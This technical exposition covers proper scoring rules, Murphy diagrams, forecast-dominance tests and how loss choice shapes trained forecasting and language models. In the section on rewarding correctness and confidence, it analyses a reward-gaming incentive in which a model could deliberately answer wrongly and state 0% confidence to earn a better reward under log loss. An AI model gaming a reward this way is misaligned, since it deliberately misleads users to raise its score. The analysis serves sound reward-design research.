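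A Poisson model, a standard model for counts, requires the mean and variance to be equal. Suppose the true mean is 2 and the true variance is 6, so the average square is 10. Fitting only the mean gives an estimated variance of 2. Fitting only the average square gives about 2.7, which is closer but still far too low, and minimizing any weighted sum of the squared errors in the two gives something in between. Someone who wants the variance should therefore put all the weight on the average square. That also raises the estimated mean to about 2.7, so someone who wants the mean should put all the weight on the mean instead.

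## The case for ranking only when every proper loss agrees

An evaluator who doesn't know how people will use a forecast can also refuse to choose a loss. On this view, one forecaster is better than another only if it dominates, meaning it does at least as well under every proper loss. If neither dominates, the evaluator declares no winner.

Ehm and colleagues take a milder position. They accept Patton's advice that anyone who rewards forecasters should announce a single loss in advance, but point out that often nobody can name one. For example, a national weather centre has too many kinds of user, and some clients keep their costs secret. In such cases they recommend comparing forecasters at every decision threshold.

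### Reading a Murphy diagram

A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average elementary score against the decision threshold t. Every proper loss is a weighted mixture of elementary scores, so a forecaster whose curve is never above another's does at least as well under every proper loss. Ehm and colleagues named the diagram after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who drew similar plots in the 1970s.

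Suppose two forecasters, J and K, give the chance of ice on five nights.

| Night | J | K | Ice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | No |
| 2 | 10% | 30% | No |
| 3 | 10% | 30% | Yes |
| 4 | 60% | 80% | Yes |
| 5 | 60% | 80% | No |

At a threshold of 20%, a council that relies on J salts the road on the last two nights. It loses 0.2 by salting needlessly on night 5 and 0.8 by doing nothing on night 3, an average of 0.20 over the five nights. A council that relies on K salts every night and loses 0.2 on each of the three nights without ice, an average of 0.12. The same calculation at other thresholds gives more points on the two curves.

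| Threshold | J's average | K's average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 45% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

K's curve is lower for thresholds between 10% and 30%, and J's is lower between 60% and 80%. Elsewhere they coincide, because both forecasters lead to the same decisions. Neither dominates, so the council should use K, while a haulier who cancels deliveries when the chance of ice exceeds 70% should use J. Comparing Brier scores would not have revealed this difference, because each score is twice the area under the forecaster's curve, and both are 0.27.

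Checking a few thresholds is enough to tell whether one forecaster dominates. On any one night, the two elementary scores differ only if the threshold t lies between the two forecasts, and there the difference is a straight line in t. The average difference is therefore made of straight pieces that can break only at forecast values, so its highest and lowest values occur at or just below a forecast. In the example, K's average minus J's is −0.14 at 10%, −0.02 just below 30%, 0.04 at 60% and 0.12 just below 80%. The sign changes, so neither forecaster dominates in this sample. The same check works for forecasts of a mean. For quantiles it must also include the observed outcomes, because the difference can jump there too.

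Ehm and colleagues used the diagram to compare two sets of probabilities that the US economy was shrinking in the current quarter. One came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the other from a statistical model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Over 186 quarters, the survey's curve was lower at every threshold. The forecasters had seen news from that quarter, which the model did not use.

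### Allowing for chance

One curve can lie below another by chance, so Ehm and colleagues draw a 95% confidence band around the difference at each threshold. In the recession data, the band excludes zero at low thresholds, which makes the survey's lead more secure there than elsewhere. But these bands are pointwise, meaning that each has its own 5% chance of missing the true difference. The chance that at least one misses is higher, so a claim about all thresholds needs a joint test.

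In *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization*, Ehm and Krüger (2017) propose a dominance test that makes very few assumptions about how the data arise. To test whether the first forecaster dominates, they compute the difference between the two forecasters' elementary scores for each event and average these differences at every threshold. They record the highest point of the resulting curve, where the first forecaster does worst relative to the second. Then they repeatedly flip the signs of the events' differences at random and count how often the curve peaks at least as high. The validity of this one-sided test depends on an inequality that they conjectured but did not prove.

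Barendse and Patton (2021) propose a different test in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*. The shape parameter can be the threshold in a Murphy diagram or, in other problems, an investor's aversion to risk. At each value, they divide the average difference in loss by an estimate of its variability, and the largest ratio is the test statistic. To estimate how large it could be by chance, they resample the data in blocks of consecutive periods, which preserves most of the dependence between one period and the next. In their simulations, the older Wald test rejected a true hypothesis up to 50% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The Bonferroni correction, which demands stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows, was too cautious and missed real differences.

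Both tests assume that the evaluator fixes the sample size in advance. But forecasts arrive one at a time, and an evaluator may be tempted to stop once the results look convincing. In a simulation by Henzi and Ziegel, common tests with a nominal error rate of 5% had actual error rates of up to 15% when the evaluator could stop early. They replace these tests with a betting game.

Suppose one forecaster says 10% and a rival says 20%. The 10% forecast is at least as good under every proper loss only if the true probability is 10% or less. An evaluator who doubts that it is can start with £1 and bet on the event at odds that would be fair if its probability were 10%. Staking a ninth of the money doubles it if the event happens and loses the stake if it does not. The evaluator then repeats such bets with the money that remains, setting the odds from each new pair of forecasts. If the first forecaster's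 forecast is at least as good under every proper loss each time, the money cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches £20 is at most 5%, so the evaluator can stop at any time. Allowing this makes real differences harder to detect, although in a study of rainfall forecasts the new tests and the usual ones led to the same conclusions.

All of these tests try to reject the hypothesis that one forecaster dominates the other. Rejecting "B dominates A" shows only that A is better at some threshold or, in Henzi and Ziegel's version, on some occasion. Failing to reject "A dominates B" may only mean that the sample is small. Barendse and Patton sensibly test in both directions, but even rejecting "B dominates A" and not rejecting "A dominates B" doesn't establish that A dominates. Someone who will claim superiority only when every proper loss agrees must therefore accept this weaker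 evidence or hardly ever make a claim.

### How often one forecaster dominates

Ehm and colleagues drew Murphy diagrams for the ten forecasters and 21 questions that Merkle and Steyvers had ranked under three losses. They describe these data as artificial, made to resemble forecasts from the public website. One forecaster dominates the other in only three of the 45 pairs. Forecaster 3 dominates forecasters 6 and 8, and forecaster 5 dominates forecaster 10.

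Dominance is easier to find when one forecaster is plainly noisier than the other. Krüger and Ziegel work out conditions for dominance when forecasts are jointly normal with the outcome and correct on average. The slope of the straight line that best predicts the outcome from the forecast is 1 if the forecaster is calibrated and below 1 if the forecasts are too extreme. If both forecasters have slopes between 0 and 1, one dominates when its forecasts vary less but have at least as high a covariance with the outcome.

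They applied this to US inflation from 1984 to 2018, comparing the Survey of Professional Forecasters with two simple rules, one that repeats the latest value and one that averages the latest four. For the current quarter, the survey's forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.92 and a slope of 0.90, compared with 1.16 and 0.47 for the rule that repeats the latest value. The survey's covariance with the outcome was also higher, at about 0.76 compared with 0.63, so the conditions imply that the survey dominates. Across five forecast horizons and both rules, the conditions implied that the survey dominates in six of ten comparisons and left the other four undecided. Bootstrap tests gave broadly similar results.

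The two rules are minimal benchmarks, though, and professionals should beat them. Krüger and Ziegel also had to leave out economic growth and consumer price inflation, because those series were clearly not normally distributed.

### Curves that cross once

A single crossing is the mildest way for dominance to fail, and Delong and Wüthrich show that it still allows a ranking under many losses. In one of their examples, two calibrated models have an average forecast of 10, perhaps for the cost of an insurance customer's claims. The first model never forecasts below 7.5, and half of its forecasts are below 7.9, but a few are very high. The second forecasts as low as 5, and its forecasts are more evenly spread. The second model does better at low thresholds, where it separates low-cost customers from average ones, and the first does better at high thresholds.

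The first model's forecasts have a variance of 335, against 43 for the second. Since both models are calibrated, the first has the lower squared error, which weights all thresholds equally. Its total advantage above the crossing must therefore exceed its total disadvantage below it. Giving more weight to higher thresholds can only strengthen this result, so the first model also ranks higher under every loss whose weight function rises with the threshold. If the weight falls with the threshold, the ranking depends on how steeply it falls. Delong and Wüthrich derive rankings of this kind from third-degree stochastic dominance, which economists use to compare income distributions.

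They also warn against ranking models by the Gini index, a measure of how unequal the forecasts are, as actuaries often do. The index ranks the second model first, at 0.26 against 0.21. Delong and Wüthrich prove that it weights thresholds according to each model's own forecasts, so it evaluates the two models by different standards, even though it seems to avoid the choice of a loss.

### The informativeness gap

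When neither forecaster dominates, it may still matter how much a user could lose by relying on the wrong one. Feng and colleagues define the informativeness gap of one forecaster over another as the most that any user could gain by switching to the first. To make users comparable, they consider only decisions in which each action's payoff differs by at most 1 between the two outcomes. The gap applies to miscalibrated forecasters too. By their formula, it is twice the greatest vertical distance by which the first forecaster's Murphy curve lies below the second's. If the gap is zero, the second forecaster dominates.

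Of the two calibrated rain forecasters described earlier, the generalist has its greatest advantage in average elementary score, 0.07, at a threshold of 50%, so its gap over the specialist is 0.14. The specialist's greatest advantage is 0.032, at 20% and 80%, a gap of 0.064. A company that must offer everybody the same forecast could choose the generalist, knowing that no user would lose more than 0.064.

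This rule ranks any pair with unequal gaps, but the ranking can be a poor one. Forecasters G and H predict ice for councils with thresholds between 10% and 30%. G overstates the risk on the safer nights (25% instead of 15%), and H overstates it on the icier ones (80% instead of 60%). H's gap over G is 0.10, and G's gap over H is 0.20. Minimizing the worst loss means choosing G, even though every council does at least as well with H. The rule protects a user with a threshold just below 80%, even if no such user exists. It also puts all users' stakes on the same scale, which is a judgement about whose losses count.

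### U-calibration

Computer scientists have a related guarantee for forecasts made day by day, with no assumption about what produces the outcomes. Since there may be no true probability to compare a forecast with, *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) compares the forecaster with someone who states the event's overall frequency every day, a number known only afterwards. The paper calls the difference in their total losses "regret", which is different from the regret defined earlier using the true distribution. The U-calibration error is the largest such difference over all proper losses with values between −1 and 1.

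This error can be large even when the Brier score is good. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster always says 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time, on wet and dry days alike. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every day. A gambler must bet every day on either rain or dry weather. A bet on rain wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet on dry weather wins 0.1 or loses 0.9, so betting on rain is better whenever the chance of rain exceeds 10%. With the constant forecast of 50%, the gambler always bets on rain and makes 0.40 a day on average. A gambler who follows the forecaster with the better Brier score makes only 0.30, because each day of unexpected rain loses 0.9.

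Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for every bounded proper loss, a model can do as well as the constant forecast under that loss but worse than the constant forecast under another such loss.

Calibration offers this protection, because the U-calibration error is never more than four times the usual calibration error, which adds up the gaps between forecasts and observed frequencies. But a forecaster can protect users without being calibrated. If a forecaster always says 50%, correctly, and we shift each forecast by a tiny, different amount towards what actually happened, no forecast occurs twice. The measured calibration error becomes enormous, but no user is worse off. U-calibration is easier to achieve because it does not count such harmless errors. In the worst case, calibration error over T days must grow at least as fast as T^0.528, while Kleinberg and colleagues have a method that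 keeps the expected U-calibration error to the order of √T.

They also show that checking one threshold at a time finds at least half of the worst-case error, so a Murphy diagram contains most of the information needed. But they prove that with four or more outcomes, no family of simple losses with a finite number of parameters can generate all the proper losses. U-calibration can still be computed in that case, but the Murphy diagram has no counterpart.

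A low U-calibration error, like good calibration, does not show that forecasts are informative. A forecaster who predicts the overall frequency every day has an error of zero.

### What carries over from one loss to another

A forecaster's average loss splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part measures the gap between the forecasts and the frequencies that followed them. The refinement part is the loss that would remain after replacing every forecast with the matching frequency, so it reflects how well the forecaster separates days into different groups. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) ask whether success under the Brier score carries over to other bounded proper losses.

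The calibration part of any bounded proper loss is at most a constant times the square root of the calibration part of the Brier score, so if the Brier score's calibration part shrinks to zero, the calibration part of every other bounded proper loss does too. The same is not true of refinement, as a ten-day example shows.

| Days | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
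| 1 | 20% | 100% | Rain |
| 2 | 20% | 0% | Dry |
| 3–5 | 20% | 50% | Dry |
| 6–8 | 80% | 50% | Rain |
| 9 | 80% | 100% | Rain |
| 10 | 80% | 0% | Dry |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so their losses consist of refinement alone. The second has the lower Brier score, 0.150 against 0.160, but the first has the lower spherical loss, 0.1754 against 0.1757.

Foster and Hart say that a forecaster "calibeats" a rival if its total loss is no higher than the refinement part of the rival's loss. This is a stronger result than a lower score, because the forecaster would do at least as well even if the rival corrected all its calibration errors. In the example, the second forecaster calibeats the first under the Brier score but not under the spherical loss.

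Foster and Hart's remedy is to calibrate the new forecasts separately for each forecast the rival might make. On days 3 to 5, the first forecaster says 20%, the second says 50%, and it never rains. On days 6 to 8, the first says 80%, the second says 50%, and it always rains. Someone who looked at both forecasts could have learned this pattern and been certain on all ten days. Foster and Hart call a forecaster that uses the rival's forecasts in this way a complete calibeater, and prove that the guarantee then holds for every bounded proper loss at once.

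A simpler method is to state the past frequency of rain on days when the rival made the same forecast. This works for losses that change smoothly, but can fail for a user with a sharp threshold. If dry and wet days alternate and the rival always makes the same forecast, the running frequency stays at or just below 50%, and a user who expects rain whenever the forecast is at least 50% is wrong every day.

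These results suggest that an evaluator who finds no dominance should consider combining the forecasters before choosing between them. But complete calibeating needs a lot of data because it must learn a frequency for each combination of forecasts, and the guarantees for bounded losses do not cover log loss.

### When someone has to choose

The strict view gives forecasters an easy way to avoid losing. In the diagram for the ten forecasters, Ehm and colleagues find that forecaster 9 has the lowest score for thresholds between 2% and 4%. That is enough to prevent any other forecaster from dominating forecaster 9, even though very few users may have thresholds in that range. A company that replaced its current model only when a new one dominated it could keep a mediocre model for years for a similar reason. It would be choosing to keep that model without weighing the losses each model causes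 its users.

A less strict version requires agreement only over the thresholds that matter. H dominates G over the councils' range of 10% to 30%, but not over all thresholds. The evaluator needs to know the range of users' thresholds but not how many users have each one, which is less than they would need to derive a complete loss from the use. Barendse and Patton add a statistical reason to narrow the range: leaving out irrelevant losses can make real differences easier to detect. As the range shrinks, verdicts become more common, and at a single threshold any two forecasters can be ranked or tied. The evaluator can report the widest range over which the verdict holds and let users with other thresholds look at the diagram.

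This kind of compromise is harder when training a model, because the usual methods adjust the model's parameters to reduce a single number. If one adjustment improves decisions at low thresholds and another improves them at high thresholds, dominance does not determine which to make, so whoever trains the model has to choose a loss before having any finished forecasts to compare.

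## What the choice of loss does to a trained model

Suppose two teams train the same model on the same data, one with log loss and the other with the Brier score. The trained models may differ for three reasons. The losses may have different optima, so that the best parameters under one are not the best under the other. Training may also follow a different path under each loss and stop before reaching either optimum. Or the difference may be noise from the particular sample of data or the random numbers used in training. More data and repeated runs reduce noise, and longer or better-tuned training can bring a model closer to its optimum, but these steps don't remove a difference between the optima.

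### Different optima

If some setting of the parameters reproduces the truth, it is the best setting for every input under any proper loss, so all strictly proper losses have the same best parameters. Patton proves this for forecasts of a mean. If no setting reproduces the truth, choosing parameters means accepting errors at some inputs to avoid errors at others, and the best compromise can depend on the loss.

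This is why the best slope changed with the parameter a in Patton's example of a straight line fitted to X² plus noise. The input X is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, and the losses have the weight function 2e^(at). Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives a weighted least-squares problem, in which each input counts in proportion to e^(a × forecast). If the line has slope b, this weighting shifts the bell curve of inputs to the right by ab and leaves its width unchanged. The least-squares line for X² has a slope of twice the mean input, so b = 2(1 + ab), which gives

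b = 2/(1 − 2a), with an intercept of 1 − b²/4.

| a | Best line | Touches the curve at | Forecast at X = 3 (truth: 9) | Mean squared distance from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.75 + X | −0.5 and 1.5 | 3.75 | 3.06 |
| 0 (squared error) | 2X | 0 and 2 | 6 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | −3 + 4X | 1 and 3 | 9 | 7.00 |

Each line crosses the curve at two points, and the loss determines where. These are the best lines with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so they differ only because the losses have different optima. But the choice of loss does not always matter when a model is misspecified. If X had a mean of zero, the best line would be flat for every value of a in the table, because the curve rises equally on both sides.

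*Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) studies the same problem for yes/no events. Its model has one parameter, θ, and forecasts a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)) for an input x. Elliott et al. generated a million observations from curves that this model cannot reproduce and found the best θ under several losses. The two asymmetric losses have the weights 1/t, which emphasizes low thresholds, and 1/(1 − t), which emphasizes high ones. The table shows three of their cases, with the true probability q expressed as log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)).

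| Loss | −0.5x + 0.2x³, x from −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.5x + 0.2x³, x from −1 to 4 | −0.5x + 0.2x², x from −2.5 to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.22 | 0.60 | −0.44 |
| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.51 | −0.44 |
| Spherical loss | 0.21 | 0.45 | −0.44 |
| Low-threshold loss | 0.22 | 0.46 | −0.33 |
| High-threshold loss | 0.22 | 0.66 | −0.64 |

The losses almost agree in the first case because of a symmetry. The true probability at −x is one minus the true probability at x, the model has the same property, and the inputs are spread evenly around zero. Changing the sign of every input and swapping "yes" and "no" therefore leaves the problem unchanged but turns the low-threshold loss into the high-threshold loss, so the two have the same best θ. Log loss is their sum, since 1/t + 1/(1 − t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), so it shares that θ.

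The second case has the same true curve and model but a different range of inputs, and now all five losses disagree. At x = 2 the true probability is 65%, but the model forecasts 77% if fitted with log loss and 73% with the Brier score. Someone with a threshold of 75% would wrongly act on the first forecast but not the second. Elliott and colleagues find that replacing log loss with another symmetric loss changes few decisions at a threshold of 60%, but up to about 15% of them at higher thresholds. In the third case, the three symmetric losses agree and only the asymmetric ones differ.

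### Noise in small samples

If the model is correct, the losses share an optimum, but their estimates can vary by different amounts from sample to sample. Log loss is the usual choice because its estimates vary least in large samples. If the model is misspecified, less variable estimates can matter more than the right optimum, as Patton warned.

Elliott and colleagues tested this by repeatedly fitting their model to 120 observations and scoring it on later ones. They compared two strategies: fitting the model with the loss used for scoring, and always fitting it with log loss. Matching the losses gave better scores in more than half of the simulations in 13 of 20 comparisons. In the second case above, matching gave better scores 82% of the time when spherical loss was used for scoring.

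In the first case, where the optima almost coincide, matching the training loss to the evaluation loss still won 76% of the time under the Brier score, but only 23% under the boosting loss. Most of that difference must come from noise. The estimates varied slightly less under the Brier score than under log loss, and slightly more under the boosting loss. Matching is therefore a sensible default for a misspecified model, but it doesn't guarantee a better result.

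### Different paths to the same optimum

A neural network usually produces a number of any size, called a logit, and then converts it into a probability. Training repeatedly adjusts the logit in the direction that lowers the loss. For a yes/no event with a true probability of q, the slope of the expected loss with respect to the logit is

(p − q) w(p) p(1 − p),

where w is the weight function. For log loss, w(p) cancels the last two factors and leaves p − q. For the Brier score, the slope is 2p(1 − p)(p − q).

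Suppose the true probability is 50% but the model predicts 1%. The slope is −0.49 under log loss and −0.0097 under the Brier score, about a fiftieth as steep. When the model predicts 40%, the Brier slope is almost half as steep as the log slope. Multiplying the Brier score by a constant would speed up all of its corrections but not change their relative speeds. A confidently wrong model therefore takes much longer to recover under the Brier score, even though both losses would eventually bring it to 50%.

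This suggests a rough test for telling the causes apart. If each training run reached its optimum, each model would do at least as well on its own training loss as any other model from the same family. If another model in the family does better on that loss, different optima alone cannot explain the result. Either training stopped short of the optimum or chance variation in the data is responsible.

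### Training language models on other proper losses

A language model forecasts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so its log loss is the sum of the token losses. The Brier score of a whole text would also depend on the probability of every other possible text, and there are too many to count. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, a 2024 paper by Tencent researchers, avoids this problem by scoring each token separately. The resulting score is still strictly proper, because a model with the right probabilities for every next token also has the right probabilities for every text.

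The researchers first trained models from scratch to translate English into German and French and to summarize news articles. Models trained with log loss learned fastest and gave the best results on all three tasks, followed by those trained with the spherical loss and then the Brier score. They suggest that log loss benefited from steeper slopes early in training, and from learning rates and other settings that earlier researchers had chosen for it. Both explanations concern the path that training takes. At the start, a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives each one a probability of about 1/32,000. The Brier score's slope with respect to the correct token's logit is then about 1/16,000 as steep as log loss's.

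The results changed when the researchers took models already trained on log loss and fine-tuned them with the other losses. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation and are higher for better translations. The small models had the same total number of training steps under each loss. LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B are larger models that Meta released in 2023.

| Task and model | Log loss | Brier score | Spherical loss |
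|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, small model | 27.61 | 28.01 | 28.07 |
| English to French, small model | 41.92 | 42.50 | 42.09 |
| English to German, LLaMA-7B | 25.42 | 29.15 | 29.07 |
| Chinese to English, LLaMA-7B | 13.17 | 17.75 | 17.95 |
| English to German, LLaMA-13B | 29.35 | 29.54 | 29.82 |

BLEU scores only the model's final translation, so these gains do not show that its probabilities improved. The researchers also tracked the proper losses on test data. Fine-tuning with the Brier score improved both the Brier score and the spherical loss but made log loss markedly worse. This pattern would appear if the losses had different optima, but the fine-tuning was short and used settings meant for log loss, so it does not show where the optima are.

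They also found that a strictly proper loss can penalize a model very little for missing its optimum. Label smoothing, a common technique for discouraging overconfidence, trains a model to put about 90% on the observed token and spread the rest evenly. With 100 possible tokens, a model that instead puts 100% on the observed token has infinite regret under log loss, but only 0.0099 under the Brier score and less than 0.0001 under the spherical loss. In practice, models trained with these two losses largely failed to match the smoothed target. When the researchers added a logarithmic penalty for tokens with too little probability, the average BLEU score over ten translation tasks rose from 33.80 to 34.49 for the Brier score and from 33.89 to 34.43 for the spherical loss.

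More recent work uses the Brier score where log loss is unavailable or seems too harsh. Some models can generate text but can't calculate its probability, so their log loss can't be computed. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) estimates their Brier score from two samples. It adds one point for each sample that matches the real text and subtracts one if the samples match each other. On average, this gives the Brier score, apart from sign and a constant. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) uses squared scoring to train another kind of model that works with continuous quantities.

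*this-that-model-1.0* (2026) uses a mixture of log loss and the Brier score to train a system that chooses between options. It includes the Brier score because that score limits the penalty for rare, confident errors. The mixture's penalty is still unlimited, because any share of an infinite log loss is infinite. With equal shares, a threshold of 1% has 17 times the weight of a threshold of 50%, compared with 25 times under log loss alone.

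### Fine-tuning losses that are not proper

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared fine-tuning losses across eight models and 27 benchmarks. Their main alternative to log loss is −p, minus the probability of the correct token. This is the improper linear score again, and its optimum is to put everything on the likeliest token. It belongs to a family with the formula

(1 − p^α)/α,

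which approaches log loss as α approaches 0 and equals 1 − p when α = 1. These losses are all local, so log loss is the only proper one among them. The others reward exaggeration. With α = ½, for example, the best forecast is proportional to the square of the true probability, so a model facing two tokens with chances of 70% and 30% should say 84% and 16%.

Li and colleagues found that the better loss depends on how well the model predicts the material before fine-tuning, measured by the average probability it gives to the correct tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after fine-tuning for three of their comparisons. The puzzles use letters drawn with text characters.

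| Task | Model | Probability before fine-tuning | Log loss | −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | About 0.50 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Text puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | About 0.01 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

The slopes explain much of this. For the correct token's logit, the slope has size 1 − p under log loss and p(1 − p) under −p. A token with a probability of 1% therefore gets a hundredth of the correction under −p that it gets under log loss. When nearly every correct token starts at about 1%, as in the puzzles, the model hardly learns under −p. In mathematics, the model already assigns high probability to most of the right tokens, and the unlikely ones may be mostly quirks of the worked solutions. When Li and colleagues kept log loss but skipped every token with a probability below 20%, accuracy in mathematics rose to 38.2%, slightly above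 the result for −p.

The puzzles also provide unusually clear evidence of a path effect. Minimizing −p means maximizing the average probability of the correct tokens, yet training on log loss produced a higher average on the training data itself. A difference between the two losses' optima cannot explain why the model trained on −p did worse on that same loss.

These experiments provide little evidence about which of several equally proper losses to choose. They measure how often a model answers correctly, and someone who needs only the best answer may reasonably accept exaggerated probabilities. But a model's accuracy in mathematics is not a good reason to train with −p if the user needs reliable probabilities.

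### One forecasting model, five proper rewards

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters, to forecast yes/no news events, such as whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff in February 2026. The model saw news summaries from before a cutoff date and gave a probability for whether an event would happen 7 to 90 days later. The researchers used 7,076 questions for training and kept 965 for testing.

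For each training question, the model wrote eight chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability. A proper score then gave each forecast a reward. Training made chains with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Many versions of this method also divide the rewards by their spread within the group. Turtel and colleagues left this step out to preserve the proper score's incentives. The spread can depend on whether the event happens, so dividing by it could make a proper reward improper.

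They compared the log, Brier and spherical scores with two members of the beta family, Beta(2, 8), which emphasizes low thresholds, and Beta(8, 8), which emphasizes thresholds near 50%. The table gives the main results. Calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies across ten groups of forecasts. AUC measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from those that did not.

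| Training reward | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | −0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | −0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2, 8) | −0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8, 8) | −0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | −0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

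The log-trained model had the best log score and the Brier-trained model had the best Brier score, as expected if different losses have different optima. But none of the other three models had the best score on the loss it was trained on. The Brier-trained model had the best spherical and Beta(8, 8) scores, and the log-trained model had the best Beta(2, 8) score. The model trained on Beta(8, 8) was the worst of the five trained models even under Beta(8, 8).

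The result for log and Brier depends on how many forecasts are used per question and how they are combined. The table pools five forecasts per question. When Turtel and colleagues used only one, the model trained on Beta(2, 8) had the best log and Brier scores. When they took the median of five, the Brier-trained model had the best scores on both.

To see how much depended on chance, they repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each, changing nothing else.

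| Training reward | Log scores of the three runs (higher is better) | Mean | Brier scores of the three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.5096, −0.5099, −0.5184 | −0.5126 | 0.1638, 0.1644, 0.1670 | 0.1651 |
| Brier | −0.5263, −0.5268, −0.5195 | −0.5242 | 0.1682, 0.1669, 0.1635 | 0.1662 |

On average, the log-trained models did slightly better on both scores. The Brier scores of the three Brier-trained models differ by up to 0.0047, about nine times the gap between the log-trained and Brier-trained models in the main run. The main-run gap is therefore no evidence that training on the Brier score improves the Brier score.

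The evidence on the log score is somewhat stronger, because all three log-trained models beat all three Brier-trained ones. If the reward made no difference, this would happen 1 time in 20. But even a real advantage could come from either the reward's optimum or the path training took towards it.

### Similar scores with different errors

Turtel and colleagues also split the improvement over the untrained model into three parts. Bias is a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that tracks what will happen, and noise is the rest. The next table gives each part's contribution to the improvement as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score, so positive numbers are improvements.

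| Training reward | Less bias | Less noise | More information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 10.0 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 9.9 |

The two models improved by almost the same amount, but in different ways. When Turtel and colleagues analysed the three repeated runs together, the Brier-trained models still had more information, and the log-trained models still had less bias and less noise. The estimated probability of each difference was above 99.9%.

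This is the best evidence in the study that the reward affects what kind of forecaster training produces, but it depends on a statistical model that treats the forecasts as transformed normal variables, and on only three runs for each reward. The average AUC was 0.7395 for both rewards, which is compatible with the estimates because extra noise can cancel the benefit of extra information.

A user who acts on a single forecast would want little noise, but one who can combine several might prefer more information, because combining forecasts partly averages out the noise. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier score by 0.0038 for the Brier-trained model in the main run and by 0.0026 for the log-trained one.

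The study does not establish whether the differences would disappear with longer training. All five rewards were tested with the same 200 training steps and the same learning rate, without tuning for each reward. Average answer length ranged from 363 tokens with the spherical reward to 2,692 with Beta(8, 8), so the amount of computation also differed. The results come from one base model and one set of questions, and the spherical and beta rewards had only one run each. The results show that proper rewards are not interchangeable in short training runs, but they do not show which reward is best.

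### Rewarding both correctness and confidence

Unlike a forecaster of news events, a model that answers a question and then states its confidence can choose what it forecasts, because it picks the answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give a model one point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score of its stated confidence. The danger is that the model might deliberately give a wrong answer and report 0% confidence, which earns a perfect Brier score.

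If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p, the expected reward is p minus the expected loss from reporting p. For the Brier score, this is p − p(1 − p) = p². The next table compares p² with the expected reward under log loss.

| Chance of being right | Reward with Brier score | Reward with log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
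| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the Brier score, an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more, but with log loss, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right would earn more by giving an answer that is certainly wrong. Log loss is still proper here, because once the model has chosen an answer, it earns the most by honestly reporting how likely that answer is to be right.

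Damani and colleagues derive the general condition from the slope of the reward. Let λ be the number of points for a correct answer, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the losses for stating p when the answer is right and when it is wrong. As p rises, the expected reward changes at the rate

λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

Changes in the stated confidence drop out because, for a proper loss, they have no first-order effect at the truth. The term in brackets is largest at p = 0, so a better answer always earns at least as much if the loss for stating 0% is at most λ higher when the answer is right than when it is wrong. For the Brier score the difference is 1, so λ = 1 is enough.

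For log loss, the extra loss has no upper limit, so no finite number of points is enough. Raising λ reduces the problem. The reward falls as p rises for any p below 27% when λ = 1, but only for p below 0.7% when λ = 5. Restricting stated confidence to between 0.1% and 99.9%, as Turtel and colleagues did for their forecasts, would limit the extra loss to 6.9.

Any bounded proper loss satisfies the condition with a large enough λ, and some unbounded ones do too. The high-threshold loss of Elliott and colleagues is infinite when a model is certain and wrong, but it satisfies the condition with λ = 1 because the loss is only 1 when the model states 0% for a correct answer.

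Damani and colleagues tested the Brier version on Qwen2.5-7B. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, the model trained this way answered 62.1% correctly, compared with 63.0% for the model trained for correctness alone, and its calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On mathematics problems, its accuracy was 72.7% instead of 72.9%, and its calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26.

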